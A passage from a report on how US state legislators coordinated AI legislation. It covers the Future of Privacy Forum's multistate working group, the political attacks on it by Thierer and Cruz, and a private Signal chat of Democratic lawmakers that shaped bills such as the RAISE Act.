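The working group grew out of state privacy legislation, on which Maroney had led a similar group. Technology companies told legislators in that group that they disliked following different rules in each state. Maroney planned the AI group in the spring of 2023. That August, at a national meeting of state legislators in Indianapolis, he and others announced an effort to write bills with "unified language", according to Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology*. Rodriguez said then that the group would not "look at excessively regulating" AI.

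More than 60 legislators from over half the states began meeting in September 2023. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney chaired its bipartisan steering committee, which included Rodriguez and Capriglione. Maureen Mahoney, who had described the pressure of privacy lobbying to Feathers and Ng, also served on the committee as an official of California's privacy agency.

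The Future of Privacy Forum ran the meetings. Open sessions with presentations by outside experts alternated with closed ones for legislators, officials and their staff. All followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The steering committee chose the topics and speakers, and the Forum helped find the speakers, according to the Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. The group heard from both companies and their critics. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas in March 2024, and in January 2025 a lawyer from EPIC asked the group for broad definitions, strong enforcement and a right to sue (EPIC, 2025).

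In an open letter that IAPP published in December 2024, legislators from 32 states announced that they would release draft models by early January and hold online sessions to collect comments. The signers included Monique Priestley of Vermont and Whitney Westerfield of Kentucky, both of whom had faced the privacy lobbying that Politico covered. The group as a whole did not adopt a model bill, and the legislators wrote that one member's draft did not imply endorsement by any other member. This arrangement let a Republican in Texas and a Democrat in Connecticut work from similar text without answering for each other's bills. It also made it hard for outsiders to tell who was responsible for the shared text.

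### The campaign against the Future of Privacy Forum

Free-market groups blamed the working group for the bills. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in March 2025 that "copycat" versions of the working group's algorithmic discrimination bill were pending in about a dozen states. He argued that the bills imported a European approach of regulating systems before anyone has proved harm, and that civil rights and consumer protection laws already covered those harms. Thierer had confronted the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media that January. Polonetsky answered that the Forum was a "neutral facilitator".

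On February 25 he published a longer reply, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to its original announcement of the group. He wrote that legislators set the agenda, that the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill, and that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He added that more than 90 percent of the Forum's funding came from the private sector and that none of its government grants paid for the working group. He also announced that the Forum would stop supporting the group, to protect its reputation for neutrality.

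Senator Ted Cruz took up the matter six weeks later in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), which he chairs. He accused the Forum of hiding its past support for President Biden's executive order on AI. The Forum had retitled a 2024 press release about two federal grants and removed references to equity. Cruz asked whether the grants had influenced the Forum's work in the states and demanded records of its meetings and the names of staff who had worked with the group. He also complained that the Forum would not name the group's members beyond the steering committee.

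Cruz supported the charge about the press release with an archived copy of the original, but he gave no evidence that federal money paid for the working group. Polonetsky's figure for private funding is a better reply to Cruz's suspicion than to the concern Feathers and Ng raised in 2022 about the Forum's technology funders.

Other organisations offered legislators new places to meet. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first session of its State AI Policy Forum on September 26, 2025. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes invitation-only meetings under the Chatham House Rule, where legislators choose the topics. The Future Caucus, a nonprofit for younger politicians, started a task force led by Priestley, a Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican.

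### The legislators' Signal group

In March 2026, Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* described a much smaller group, "Frontier AI Legislators", a private chat that Bores had started the year before on the messaging app Signal. Its nine members were all Democrats, from California, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, Rhode Island and Vermont.

Members say they use the chat to share and adapt bill language and to check what lobbyists tell them. Bores said they had realised that lobbyists were "going state by state, and sometimes saying different things to different people". Priestley called work on AI bills isolating, because often only one or two people in a legislature take the lead. In the chat she can ask whether others are facing the same pressure. Bauer-Kahan, whose California bill Workday had helped develop, uses it to check whether lobbyists' accounts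 are consistent. Bores also described a larger aim of coordinating on a national standard, because Congress has failed to set one.

The members' advice changed at least one bill. While working on the RAISE Act, Bores and his co-sponsor came to see its section on third-party audits as too weak. Others in the chat worried that lobbyists would cite the weak version in other states as the most any legislature should require. Partly for that reason, Bores and his co-sponsor removed the section and saved it for a separate bill.
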